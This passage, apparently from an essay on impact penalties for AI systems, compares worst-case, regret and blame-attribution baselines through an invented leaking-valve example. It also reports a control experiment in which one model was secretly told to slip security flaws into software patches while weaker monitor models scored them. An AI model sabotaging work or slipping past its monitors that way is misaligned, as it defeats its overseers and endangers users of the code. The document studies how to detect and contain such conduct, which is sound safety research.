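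Their computer model of the comparison removes blue and lets red continue, with some randomness, but keeps red close to its actual path until there is a reason to leave it. This resembles what Krakovna and colleagues wanted for the person and the vase, and it is possible for the same reason, which is that red is simulated.

In a third experiment, the red figure failed after meeting the same blue figure again. Participants who had watched the first meeting, and so knew what red should have learned from it, rated red's responsibility at 73 on average, compared with 44 among those who had not watched it. Blue's responsibility fell from 60 to 50. Participants seem to have held red to a norm, blaming it for not doing what a sensible figure would have done. Wu and colleagues leave open how people choose a comparison. People might imagine blue absent, somebody else in the same role, or a "reasonable"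 person.

If people judge factories in the same way, blame is a poor substitute for an estimate of the AI's effect. People will put more of the blame for the next flood on a technician who has already slept through three alarms, and less on an AI that stood by. But the missed alarms are also evidence that $q$ is low, which is when the AI's help would have prevented the most damage.

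## Worst-case baselines over a set of plausible behaviours

Suppose we know from the records only that the technician closes between 60% and 95% of leaking valves. A careful designer might have the AI assume the worst case, which could mean either the least reliable technician (60%) or the technician who makes the AI's own action most harmful. If the AI is blocking the door, the second is the most reliable technician (95%), because blocking that technician leaves the most valves leaking that would otherwise have been closed.

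### Three ways to calculate a worst case

The behaviour set, $B$, contains every bystander behaviour the designer considers plausible, without singling one out as true. In this example, each behaviour $b$ is a value of $q$ between 0.6 and 0.95. Let $L(a,b)$ be the expected loss if the AI takes action $a$ and bystanders behave as $b$. During a leak, the null action has an expected loss of $100(1-q)$, which is 40 with the least reliable technician and 5 with the most reliable.

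A worst-case baseline uses whichever member of $B$ is least favourable by some stated criterion. At least three formulas fit that description. The first is the largest paired difference:

$$\max_{b\in B}\,\bigl[L(a,b)-L(\text{null},b)\bigr]$$

It assumes the same technician in both worlds, then looks for the technician who makes the difference largest. The next formula finds the worst case in each world separately and subtracts one from the other:

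$$\max_{b\in B}L(a,b)-\max_{b\in B}L(\text{null},b)$$

The last one subtracts the *best* case without the action from the worst case with it:

$$\max_{b\in B}L(a,b)-\min_{b\in B}L(\text{null},b)$$

Applied to the leak, they give these charges:

| What the AI does during a leak | Expected loss | Largest paired difference | Difference of worst cases | Worst minus best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the technician | 100 | 95 | 60 | 95 |
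| Distracts the technician, so that $q$ drops to 0.6 | 40 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Scratches a pump, which adds 5 of damage | 10 to 45 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Nothing | 5 to 40 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

(The table follows from the formulas and the invented numbers.)

The difference of worst cases penalises obstruction too little. It subtracts the 40 that the worst plausible technician would have lost anyway from the AI's penalty, so an AI can make a good technician do as badly as that one without being penalised. If $B$ also included a technician who never comes, blocking the door would go unpenalised too, as it does under the passive assumption.

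Worst minus best has the opposite fault. It charges 35 for doing nothing, because it compares a bad technician in one world with a good one in the other and attributes the difference to the AI. Whether this matters depends on how the designer uses the charge. If the AI maximises its reward minus the charge, the 35 is added to every option and cancels out. The charge for blocking the door is then 60 more than the charge for doing nothing, the same as with the difference of worst cases. Only the paired formula makes it 95 more.

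The 35 causes a problem if the AI may take only actions with a charge below 30. This limit rules out scratching the pump, which is reasonable, but it also rules out actions that add 1 of damage or none at all. Doing nothing is over the limit too, but the AI does nothing anyway once it has rejected everything else. Uncertainty about the technician stops it from acting, even though its own actions hardly affect that uncertainty.

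A limit on the worst case without a baseline has a similar problem. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tests a guardrail that uses the highest estimate of an action's chance of harm among sufficiently plausible theories. In simulations, the guardrail tended to overestimate the danger and became extremely conservative as the set of theories grew. During a leak, a test like this could reject standing by, since the highest plausible chance of a flood is already 40%.

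The difference of worst cases is never greater than the largest paired difference, which is never greater than worst minus best. For the behaviour that is worst when the AI acts, the paired difference is at least the difference of worst cases, because the loss it subtracts can't be more than the largest possible loss under the null action. No paired difference can be greater than worst minus best, which subtracts the smallest loss under the null action from the largest loss when the AI acts. All three charges are equal when bystanders' behaviour doesn't change the loss under the null action. If the AI starts a leak in a sound valve, for instance, each formula gives 40.

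The paired formula also keeps the advantages of holding people to a norm. It gives a penalty of 95 for blocking the technician, and 100 for smashing a valve if the chance that somebody else would have broken it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Unlike the norm, it also gives a penalty of 40 for causing a leak that the technician is supposed to repair.

### What has to match in the two worlds

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) presents a method meant to replace a business's current decision policy with one guaranteed to do at least as well, even when the company's model of its environment is inaccurate. An example in the paper shows why pairing matters. The new policy gains 1 at a step where the model is accurate, and then both policies face the same uncertain step, which is worth either 10 or −10. The new policy therefore earns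 11 or −9 and the old one 10 or −10, so the new policy is better by 1 in each case.

The standard test compares the new policy's worst result with the old policy's best. Here those are −9 and 10, so the test rejects the new policy even though it is better by 1 in every case. Petrik and colleagues point out that even the old policy may fail this test when compared with itself. This is the same fault as giving a penalty of 35 for doing nothing.

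Their paired version is harder to compute. They prove that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. As a shortcut, they assume that the model is exactly right about the old policy, for which a company usually has plenty of data. In a simulated customer-service problem, the shortcut did much better than the standard test when data was scarce. It would be less useful for the valve, because uncertainty about the technician is uncertainty about what happens under the null action. The shortcut would assume a single value of $q$, which is reasonable only after years of watching the technician work without the AI.

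Pairing can also be too strict. For the clumsy visitor and the vase, Krakovna and colleagues wanted to hold every chance event fixed in both worlds. In any one leak, the technician either would or wouldn't have come, so blocking the door adds either 100 or 0. The largest difference over single events is then 100 for any technician who ever closes a valve, however rarely. Pairing by disposition is looser because it averages over luck, as Lindner and colleagues recommend, but separately for each value of $q$.

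Pairing can also be too loose. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) study decisions such as whom to send on a job training course, using records of people who chose for themselves whether to enrol. Keen people may both enrol more often and earn more, so the records give only a range for what each person would earn with the course and another for what they would earn without it. The paper defines the worst case as a paired difference, but nothing in its model links the two ranges, so the worst case combines the lowest earnings with the course and the highest without it. The paired formula then gives the same answer as worst minus best, except that leaving somebody off the course still counts as no change.

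The same would happen if $B$ allowed the technician to be excellent when the AI does nothing and poor whenever it acts. Scratching the pump would again carry a penalty of 40. Allowing this difference may be reasonable, because a technician who sees an AI working on a leak may pay less attention. The designer therefore has to specify both how reliable a person might be and how far that person's behaviour can differ between the two worlds.

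### Rewarding an AI for the worst future it might leave

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include a worst case in the AI's reward. Their agent has a set of value functions, each of which gives the total reward that somebody could expect from then on, starting from a given state. The set might describe several different people, or several guesses about one person. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

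$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s'),$$

where $\alpha_2$ is the caring coefficient and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The minimum covers every value function with a probability above zero.

When several agents want to play with the same doll, an agent with this reward leaves it at the spot that minimises the furthest agent's distance to it, rather than close to most of them.

A set of value functions is rougher than a behaviour set, because each function combines what somebody wants with what they will do. The formula also has no baseline. Adding one would mean subtracting the worst case under the null action, which is a fixed number, so the reward for every option would fall equally. An AI with this reward therefore makes the same choices as one that uses the difference of worst cases, and it is just as lenient about obstruction. If two places for the doll are equally far from the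 furthest agent, the extra reward is the same for both, even if one is much less convenient for everybody else.

The worst case also doesn't depend on how likely each value function is to be right, so one with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a near certainty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues think this may be desirable for avoiding rare disasters.

They warn that rewards of this type can give an agent a reason never to finish, since the bill for its effect on others arrives at the end. A worst case makes this more likely. Suppose the agent loses 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Going on forever then costs 100 in total, so the agent prefers never to finish if the future it would leave is worth less than −100 after weighting by $\alpha_2$. An average of −60 wouldn't produce that result, but a worst case of −150 would. (These figures are illustrative. The experiments did not test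 this.)

### An insurance premium for each action

The closest published formula to the largest paired difference comes from insurance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper from May, proposes that an AI agent should pay a charge before each action with outside consequences, such as making a payment or deleting a database table. Let $\rho_M(a)$ be the risk of action $a$ under environment model $M$, and let $a^0$ be a safe default. The authority premium is

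$$\max_{M}\,\bigl[\rho_M(a)-\rho_M(a^0)\bigr]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The same model appears on both sides, so the comparison is paired. Chen describes the models only as admissible models of the environment. Letting each one contain a different technician is an interpretation, though the formula allows it.

If risk is expected loss, the premium for blocking the technician is 95, as before. Chen's preferred measure gives extra weight to large losses, which lowers the premium. With one moderate setting, a 5% chance of losing 100 counts as about 14 instead of 5, so the premium falls to 86. A risk-averse AI puts less value on a technician who might fail, so it counts blocking the door as a smaller loss.

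The safe default is the least committing action that still serves the same purpose, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract fixes the default in advance so that the company running the AI can't see the charge first and then pick the default that makes it smallest. Another possible safeguard is to take the largest harm over all possible defaults, but Richens and colleagues found this undesirable in every example they explored. With the valve, it would make standing by count as a harm of up to 10, because closing the valve loses 30 and waiting might lose 40.

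Some safe defaults make the baseline depend on a bystander. In a companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), the default for a large payment is to draft it for human approval, and the default for anything that binds an outside party is to pass it to a human operator. Suppose a mistaken payment would lose 1,000, and the approver catches between 60% and 95% of such mistakes. The draft then has an expected loss between 50 and 400, and the premium for paying without approval is 950, measured against the lowest of these losses. An AI that assumed a careless approver, who catches only 60% of mistakes, would calculate a premium of 600, and one that assumed an approver who catches none would calculate a premium of zero.

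Chen also defines a second quantity, robust capital, which is the greatest risk of any permitted action under any model. Robust capital is 40 if the AI may only stand by and 100 if it may also block the door. The increase of 60 is again the difference between the worst cases. If the AI could already do something else that might lose 100, permission to block the door would add nothing to robust capital, even though the premium would still be 95. Chen therefore separates the premium, which prices an action, from robust capital, which measures how much a company might need in reserve.

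Each charge comes out of the agent's fixed budget. If a cautious estimate of the next charge exceeds what remains, the system blocks the action, carries out the safe default or asks a human. As long as those estimates are high enough, total charges can't exceed the budget. With a budget of 100, an AI could scratch 20 pumps if each scratch is charged at 5, but only two if each is charged at 40, the worst-minus-best figure. Chen accepts that an agent under such charges may refuse to act if it has no safer substitute, and doesn't claim that the charges always improve outcomes.

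The companion paper tested the budget in four settings, including databases and airline bookings. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457. These tests measured how much the system lets agents do, so they don't show whether it judges human approvers correctly.

### The least blame that the evidence supports

Everything so far concerns how much to charge an AI, but investigators after a flood must decide how much to blame each party. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study this problem for several agents working together when nobody knows exactly how each of them behaves. They want blame to be Blackstone-consistent, which means that no agent gets more blame than it would if everyone's behaviour were known. The term refers to the jurist William Blackstone's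 view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to achieve Blackstone consistency is to calculate an agent's blame for every plausible combination of behaviours and assign the lowest figure.

The main example uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total among contributors. An agent's blame is how much the outcome improves when its behaviour is corrected, averaged over every possible order of correcting the agents one at a time. This compares an agent's behaviour with the best it could have done, whereas an impact penalty compares it with doing nothing.

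Suppose the AI blocks the door and the factory loses 100. If the technician's $q$ was 0.95, correcting the AI first saves 95, because the AI would have stood by. Correcting it second saves 100, since a perfect technician is now free to work. Its blame is therefore 97.5, and the technician's is 2.5. If $q$ was 0.6, the AI should have closed the valve itself at a loss of 30, and the same calculation gives 85 for the AI and 15 for the technician. The least blame is thus 85 for the AI and 2.5 for the technician. That leaves 12.5 of the loss with nobody, because the AI gets the benefit of one assumption about the technician and the technician gets the benefit of another. (This is the paper's method applied to the valve.)

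Triantafyllou and colleagues tested several ways of dividing blame in two small simulations. In one, an agent steered across a grid with dangerous cells while a second agent could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. In the other, four agents moved through a graph and earned a reward when they split evenly between its two levels. The researchers gave the methods inaccurate estimates of how the agents behaved, and increased the possible error step by step.

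Treating the estimates as correct typically assigned too much blame to an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. An alternative, which assumed the best joint performance that the estimates allowed, kept total blame within bounds but could still assign too much to one agent. The Blackstone-consistent version never assigned any agent too much blame, but the total it assigned shrank as uncertainty grew. It also took about 92 seconds on the graph, compared with 2 for the simple estimate.

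Another method blames each agent only for what it could have improved alone. In experiments by Triantafyllou and colleagues, its Blackstone-consistent version assigned no blame at all even at fairly low levels of uncertainty. The exact minimum improvement is hard to compute, so they used a lower bound, which subtracts the best performance without an agent's correction from the worst performance with it. This may be part of the reason for the lack of blame, because the two terms can assume different behaviour by the other agents. In the scratched pump example, the same calculation would compare the smallest loss with the scratch, which is 10, to the largest loss without it, which is 40. The AI would then appear to have saved the factory 30 and would escape blame for damage it certainly did.

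Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning too little blame gives agents less reason to behave well, because they face smaller penalties.

### Which end of the range to use

Blocking the technician does harm of between 60 and 95, depending on the technician, and the right figure to use depends on the purpose. The designer should set the AI's penalty at 95, because a lower one may not deter it from obstructing a technician who would have saved the factory. Blackstone's worry about punishing the innocent doesn't apply to this penalty, since a number in a reward function punishes nobody. Investigators making an accusation after the event should use 60, because they don't know which kind of technician was there and can be sure only that the harm was at least 60.

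A claim of credit must also use the lower end of the range. If the AI closes a valve, it averts expected damage of between 5 and 40, so its owner can safely claim only 5. The paired formula already gives the smallest credit as well as the largest charge, because a benefit is a negative harm. Here, the largest value of $-100(1-q)$ over the set is −5, which is a credit of 5.

Charging the upper end for each action separately can add up to too much, however. Suppose the AI blocks the technician during one leak and causes another leak that the technician may repair. The separate charges are 95 and 40, a total of 135. But the first is for a very good technician and the second for a poor one, and it is the same person. For any value of $q$, the true total is

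$$100q+100(1-q)=100.$$

A designer can avoid the extra 35 by applying the formula to the whole plan instead of to each step. This is harder for penalties calculated one step at a time, such as those that use the stepwise baseline, and for budgets like Chen's.

The upper end of the range also depends on the scale used to measure impact. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above the level for abstaining. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising the chance of a flood from 5% to 10% increases the log-odds by 0.75, while raising it from 40% to 45% increases them by only 0.20. Expected damage rises by the same amount in both cases, but with log-odds the upper end comes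 from the more reliable technician.

None of this settles whether the AI should close the valve. Compared with standing by, closing it changes the loss by

$$30-100(1-q),$$

which runs from −10 with the least reliable technician to 25 with the most reliable. A penalty based on the upper end charges 25, so the AI stands by unless the task reward outweighs the charge. But suppose the designer had made closing the valve the null action. Standing by would then change the loss by between −25 and 10, the upper end would be a charge of 10, and the AI would close the valve. The formula protects whichever option the designer chose as the baseline. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this: if the range of possible effects includes zero, their paired rule keeps the baseline decision.

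Taking the worst case separately for each action gives an answer that doesn't depend on the choice of null action. Closing the valve loses at most 30 and waiting loses at most 40, so the AI closes it. But the same calculation let the AI distract a good technician without penalty. It also makes the AI stop the production line even when the technician would have caught 19 leaks in 20, because the calculation uses only the worst technician in the set.

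## Set-valued baselines and how to decide with them

If the technician closes somewhere between 60% and 95% of leaking valves, the AI averts expected damage of between 5 and 40 by closing one itself, and loses 30 in production. The records therefore don't settle whether it should. A set-valued baseline keeps that uncertainty. Instead of one figure for the effect of an action $a$, it gives one for every behaviour in the behaviour set:

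$$\{\,L(a,b)-L(\text{null},b)\;:\;b\in B\,\}$$

For closing the valve, these figures range from −10 (closing is better) to 25 (waiting is better). Each figure compares closing with waiting when the same technician is on duty.

A single number would hide this. At the midpoint, where $q$ is 0.775, waiting loses 22.5, so closing looks 7.5 worse. But the same number would describe a technician known to catch exactly 77.5% of leaks, so it doesn't show whether learning more about $q$ could change the decision. With the range, the designer can see that closing is better if $q$ is below 0.7 and worse if it is above. The range also shows when the decision doesn't depend on $q$. A stoppage that lost only 3 would be worthwhile with every technician in the set, and one that lost 45 would be worthwhile with none of them.

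### Four rules for one leak

The AI still has to decide what to do about the leak, so it needs a rule for choosing an action based on a range. The figures below are calculated from the invented example, and for now the AI must either close the valve or wait.

One rule is to minimise the worst loss. Closing the valve loses 30 and waiting could lose 40, so the AI closes it. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions some decision achieves the smallest worst-case loss. According to Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, Wald put the rule forward "without any motivation".

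Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, later supplied one. They start with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the contents of urn B are not specified. Many people would rather bet on urn A whichever colour they have to name, and no single probability for urn B can explain that. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such people have a set of probabilities in mind and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses this way. Under the distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally attractive bets is at least as attractive as either bet alone, because it hedges.

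Savage preferred to minimise the greatest *regret*, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available for the same behaviour:

$$\max_{b\in B}\,\bigl[L(a,b)-\min_{a'}L(a',b)\bigr]$$

If the AI closes the valve and the technician would have caught 95% of leaks, the regret is $30-5=25$. If it waits and the technician catches only 60%, the regret is $40-30=10$. Waiting has the smaller maximum regret, so the AI waits. With only two options, minimizing the maximum regret is the same as acting on the midpoint of the range of expected losses from waiting, which runs from 5 to 40. The AI would therefore close the valve if the stoppage lost less than 22.5.

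The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving the worst case a weight $w$ and the best case the rest. Waiting then counts as

$$40w+5(1-w)=5+35w,$$

which exceeds 30 only if $w$ is above about 0.71. The designer has to pick $w$, and no record of leaks will help, because $w$ measures how pessimistic the designer wants the AI to be.

Finally, the AI could choose an option only if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a choice objectively rational, a rule associated with Truman Bewley. It calls a choice subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Closing the valve is subjectively rational here, but neither closing nor waiting is objectively rational, so the AI needs a further instruction. It could hand the decision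 to a person, or it could follow a default, in which case whoever chose the default has made the decision.

### Asking the technician

Now suppose that the AI can ask the technician how reliable they are, and that the answer reveals $q$ exactly. Asking costs $c$. The AI then closes the valve if $q$ is below 0.7 and waits otherwise, for a total loss of

$$c+\min\bigl(30,\ 100(1-q)\bigr).$$

| Rule | Closing | Waiting | Asking first |
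|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 30 | 40 | $30+c$ |
| Greatest regret | 25 | 10 | $c$ |
| Weight $w$ on the worst case | 30 | $5+35w$ | $5+25w+c$ |
| Agreement of the whole set | Better if $q<0.7$ | Better if $q>0.7$ | No verdict |

An AI that minimises its maximum regret asks whenever $c$ is below 10. Asking always leads it to the better action, so its only regret is $c$, the penalty for asking.

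An AI that minimises its worst loss never asks unless $c$ is zero. If it asks, the worst case is that the technician is unreliable. The AI then closes the valve and loses $30 + c$, whereas closing the valve without asking would have lost it only 30. Learning that the technician is excellent would save it 25, but that saving doesn't reduce the worst-case loss.

This was Savage's reason for rejecting the rule. In his example, a man about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. A new one costs 1. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. A man who minimises his worst loss throws the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound, which Savage called "absurd on the face of it". A man who minimises regret would also replace the ladder if he had no way to test it, since wrongly replacing it has a regret of 2 and wrongly using it a regret of 9.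 But he would pay up to 2 for a conclusive test. (The regrets are arithmetic on Savage's figures.)

Hurwicz's rule falls in between. With $w$ at 0.5, the AI accepts a loss of up to 5 to learn the answer. With $w$ at 0 or 1, it accepts no loss, because the answer has no value to it under either complete optimism or complete pessimism.

Giovanni Parmigiani objected to the regret rule because he found relevant experiments that somebody minimising regret would never pay for. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, replies that one can always devise some experiment such a person would pay for, whereas in some cases no experiment has value to somebody minimising the worst loss. He adds that people who work with ordinary probabilities also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. In the valve example, suppose the technician will say only whether they catch more than 90% of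 leaks. An AI that thinks every $q$ in the range equally likely would wait whatever the answer, and so would the regret minimiser, so neither should pay for it.

A more serious worry is that the regret rule makes the AI pay too much to learn $q$. If every $q$ between 0.6 and 0.95 is equally likely, there is a 2 in 7 chance that the answer changes the AI's decision, and it then saves 5 on average. The exact value of $q$ is therefore worth about 1.4, yet the regret minimiser will pay almost 10 for it. Savage's own version of the rule lowers this limit by allowing randomisation. An AI that closes each leaking valve with probability 2/7 has an expected regret of at most 7.1, so it asks only if the question costs less than that. Using one answer for many leaks also reduces the problem. Over 20 leaks with the same technician, a question that costs 28 comes to only 1.4 per leak.

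Researchers have already used regret to choose an AI's questions, though the questions go to the AI's user. In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, described a robot that has to reach a switch and doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move a box or open a door on the way. It treats everything it hasn't asked about as forbidden. It may interrupt the user once, to ask about a few of these things, and it picks the question with the smallest greatest regret compared with any other question it could have asked. Minimising the worst loss would be no use for this. In the worst case the user forbids everything, and the robot then takes the same long way round whatever it asked, so every question looks equally good. (That is a consequence of their definitions, not one of their results.)

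Zhang and colleagues first discard anything the robot would never touch under its best plan, whatever the user permitted. In 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets, their method always found the best question by this criterion and took less time than checking every possible question. A quicker method that built up the question step by step did worse when there were many carpets. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, covers a robot that knows of no permitted route and tries to find one by asking as few questions as possible.

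### Ranges that more records cannot narrow

A longer record of the technician's work would narrow the range for $q$. Other ranges stay the same width however long anybody keeps records.

Suppose that 20 in 100 leaks caused a flood before the factory installed its AI, and that 10 in 100 do now, with nothing else changed. The AI has clearly reduced the number of floods by 10. But it may have prevented 10 and caused none, or prevented 20 and caused 10 new ones by getting in the technician's way. If $f_1$ is the flood rate with the AI and $f_0$ the rate without it, the share $h$ of leaks in which the AI causes a flood that would not otherwise have happened satisfies

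$$\max(0,\ f_1-f_0)\ \le\ h\ \le\ \min(f_1,\ 1-f_0).$$

Here that means between 0 and 10%. Data on a million more leaks would let us estimate $f_1$ and $f_0$ very precisely but wouldn't change this range, because no leak happens both with the AI and without it.

The same formula gives a range of 0 to 20% for the harm done by Richens and colleagues' drastic treatment, which kills 20% of patients when half would die untreated. To get their figure of 10%, we must also assume that the treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who wouldn't. Their gentler treatment also leaves 20% of patients dead, so the death rates give the same range. We can put its harm at 0 only because we know it does nothing to the patients it fails to cure.

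So a different kind of evidence can narrow the range. Suppose the factory's records show that 20 of every 100 leaks happen at night, that all the night leaks and none of the others used to cause floods, and that the 10 remaining floods all happen at night. Then all 10 would have happened anyway, and $h$ is 0.

Some disagreement would remain even with complete knowledge. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues use their own definition of harm to calculate that the gentler treatment harms 16% of patients and the drastic one 20%, while Richens and colleagues get 0% and 10%. Both groups agree that the drastic treatment is more harmful, but penalties based on their two definitions would differ greatly in size.

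In the factory example, the range matters if the AI gives harm extra weight. If it counts each flood it causes double, its net benefit is 10 prevented floods per 100 leaks if it caused none, and 0 if it caused 10. If it also has to weigh the system's running costs, it may be unable to tell whether it does more good than harm, and it must again choose a rule for ranges. Beckers and colleagues note that the rules for worst outcomes and for regret apply to harm as well as utility.

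### Objections to deciding by extremes

Savage's regret rule does not use probabilities. He imagined an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. A person who minimises regret tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on obsolescence, although any sensible person would have bet against it. Savage claimed only that the rule is acceptable when the greatest regret is small compared with what other serious options risk. He thought it is usually small because observation involves little loss. By that standard, the rule suits the valve case well if the AI can ask at a loss of 2, and much less well if it can't ask and must accept a regret of 10.

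Herman Chernoff found another fault, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose stopping the production line loses 20 instead of 30. Closing the valve then has a greatest regret of 15 and waiting has one of 20, so the AI closes it. Now add a third option, running the line faster during the leak. This gains 20 in production but doubles any damage, for a total gain of 10 with the best technician and a total loss of 60 with the worst. The greatest regrets become 30 for closing, 20 for waiting and 40 for speeding up, so the AI now waits because of an option it rejects. Savage compared this to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". He accepted that a rule with this fault can't claim to pick the best action, but replied that nobody had claimed it did. He thought the effect wasn't even strange for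 a committee, since a new proposal can change which compromise the members settle on. For an AI, it means that whoever writes the list of options has some control over the choice among the original ones.

Rules for sets can also give one answer before the AI learns something and another afterwards, whatever it learns. Suppose the factory has two technicians, Carla and Dan. One catches 95% of leaks and the other 60%, but nobody knows which is which, and a fair coin decides who is on duty. Before the toss, waiting has an expected loss of 22.5 whichever of them is better, so an AI that minimises its worst expected loss plans to wait. If it then hears that Carla is on duty, it closes the valve, because she may be the worse technician and waiting could have an expected loss as high as 40. It would do the same if it heard that Dan was on duty. Such an AI would accept up to 7.5 in extra expected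 loss to avoid being told who is on duty.

Savage saw a related problem for groups. Peter is certain that 55% of an electorate voted for a measure, Paul is certain that 55% voted against, and they must place one bet together. They can agree to follow the majority in a sample of 1,001 ballots, because each thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand that the sample will mislead them. Once somebody counts the sample, one of them will want to back out. Savage thought this a serious objection, especially when a planner has only imagined the group's agreement, because people won't honour "disappointing contracts they might have made but didn't".

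There are at least three replies, and each has a drawback in the technician example. First, the designer can have the AI choose a complete plan before the coin toss and keep to it, which is easier to arrange for a program than for Peter and Paul. The AI will then sometimes carry out a step that its own rule would reject at that moment. Second, the designer can enlarge the behaviour set to include the possibility that both technicians are poor. The AI then closes the valve from the start and never changes its plan, but only because the set includes a possibility the designer knows to be false. Third, the designer can have the AI change a plan only when every possibility in the set favours the change. Before the toss, both possibilities favour waiting. Afterwards only one does, so the AI keeps waiting. This works here, but it requires that all the possibilities favour the same action at the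 beginning, and for the original leak they did not.

### Adjusting the penalty after each mistake

All these rules need a behaviour set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) offers a way to do without one, by watching how often things go wrong and changing the strength of the penalty to match. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, give each possible action a score. If $v_i(a)$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default, the system picks the action that maximises

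$$U(a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\bigl|v_i(a)-v_i(a_0)\bigr|,$$

where $U$ is the main agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. After each step it observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, one violation raises $\lambda$ by as much as 19 steps without a violation lower it.

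The guarantee is that after $n$ steps, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. The second term shrinks towards zero. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks, so nobody has to estimate a probability.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each shown only four random files from the project, scored the patches. The default was the patch that took the least work.

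| Target rate of sabotaged patches | Actual rate | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but with a target of 5% it solved only about half as many issues as with no penalty, and only 2.3 percentage points more than if it had always taken the default. It did better in a text adventure game, where one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and another labelled the unethical moves. A target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward.

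Its main advantage is that it adapts as the danger changes. When the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through a run, its violation rate stayed at 6.1% against a target of 5%, compared with 18.2% for a method based on majority votes. In a small simulated world where the danger rose and fell with the seasons, it also scored higher than a penalty with a fixed $\lambda$ (70 compared with 62), with nearly the same violation rate.

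However, the guarantee assumes that the default never causes a loss, and standing by during a leak can cause one. Suppose the default is to wait, the target is one flood in ten leaks, and the technician catches 60% of leaks. Waiting then leads to floods in the other 40%. Each flood raises the weight $\lambda$, which makes the AI stick more closely to waiting, so the flood rate stays at 40% and $\lambda$ keeps rising.

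If closing the valve is the default, the method works without knowing $q$. With this technician, the AI would wait in about a quarter of leaks, since 40% of a quarter is the permitted 10%. The average loss would be 32.5 per leak, slightly more than the 30 from always closing. With a technician who catches 95%, the AI could wait every time. These results come from applying the published update rule to the valve, assuming that the AI would rather keep the line running, and are not from the paper's experiments.

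But the system can learn this only from floods. *Calibrating Conservatism* concedes that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If one flood would destroy the factory, there would be no later leak where a higher $\lambda$ could help.

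## Which behaviours count as plausible

So far, the behaviour set has contained every $q$ from 0.6 to 0.95. If a designer moves either limit, the AI's charges for doing harm change, and the AI may act differently. In this table, the AI chooses between closing a leaking valve and waiting, and each charge is the largest paired difference.

| Values of $q$ in the set | AI minimising its worst loss | AI minimising its greatest regret | Charge for blocking the technician | Charge for starting a leak |
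|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.95 | Closes | Waits | 95 | 40 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | Waits | Waits | 95 | 25 |
| 0.4 to 0.95 | Closes | Closes | 95 | 60 |
| 0 to 0.1 | Closes | Closes | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 to 1 | Waits | Waits | 100 | 5 |
| 0 to 1 | Closes | Closes | 100 | 100 |

An AI that minimises its worst loss changes its decision when the lower limit passes 0.7. One that minimises regret changes its decision when the two limits add up to 1.4, so with an upper limit of 0.95, it changes at a lower limit of 0.45.

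The original biases return in the fourth and fifth rows. If the set leaves out skilled technicians, the AI gets almost no penalty for blocking the door, as under the passive assumption. Starting leaks also gets almost no penalty if the set leaves out inattentive technicians, as under the competent assumption.

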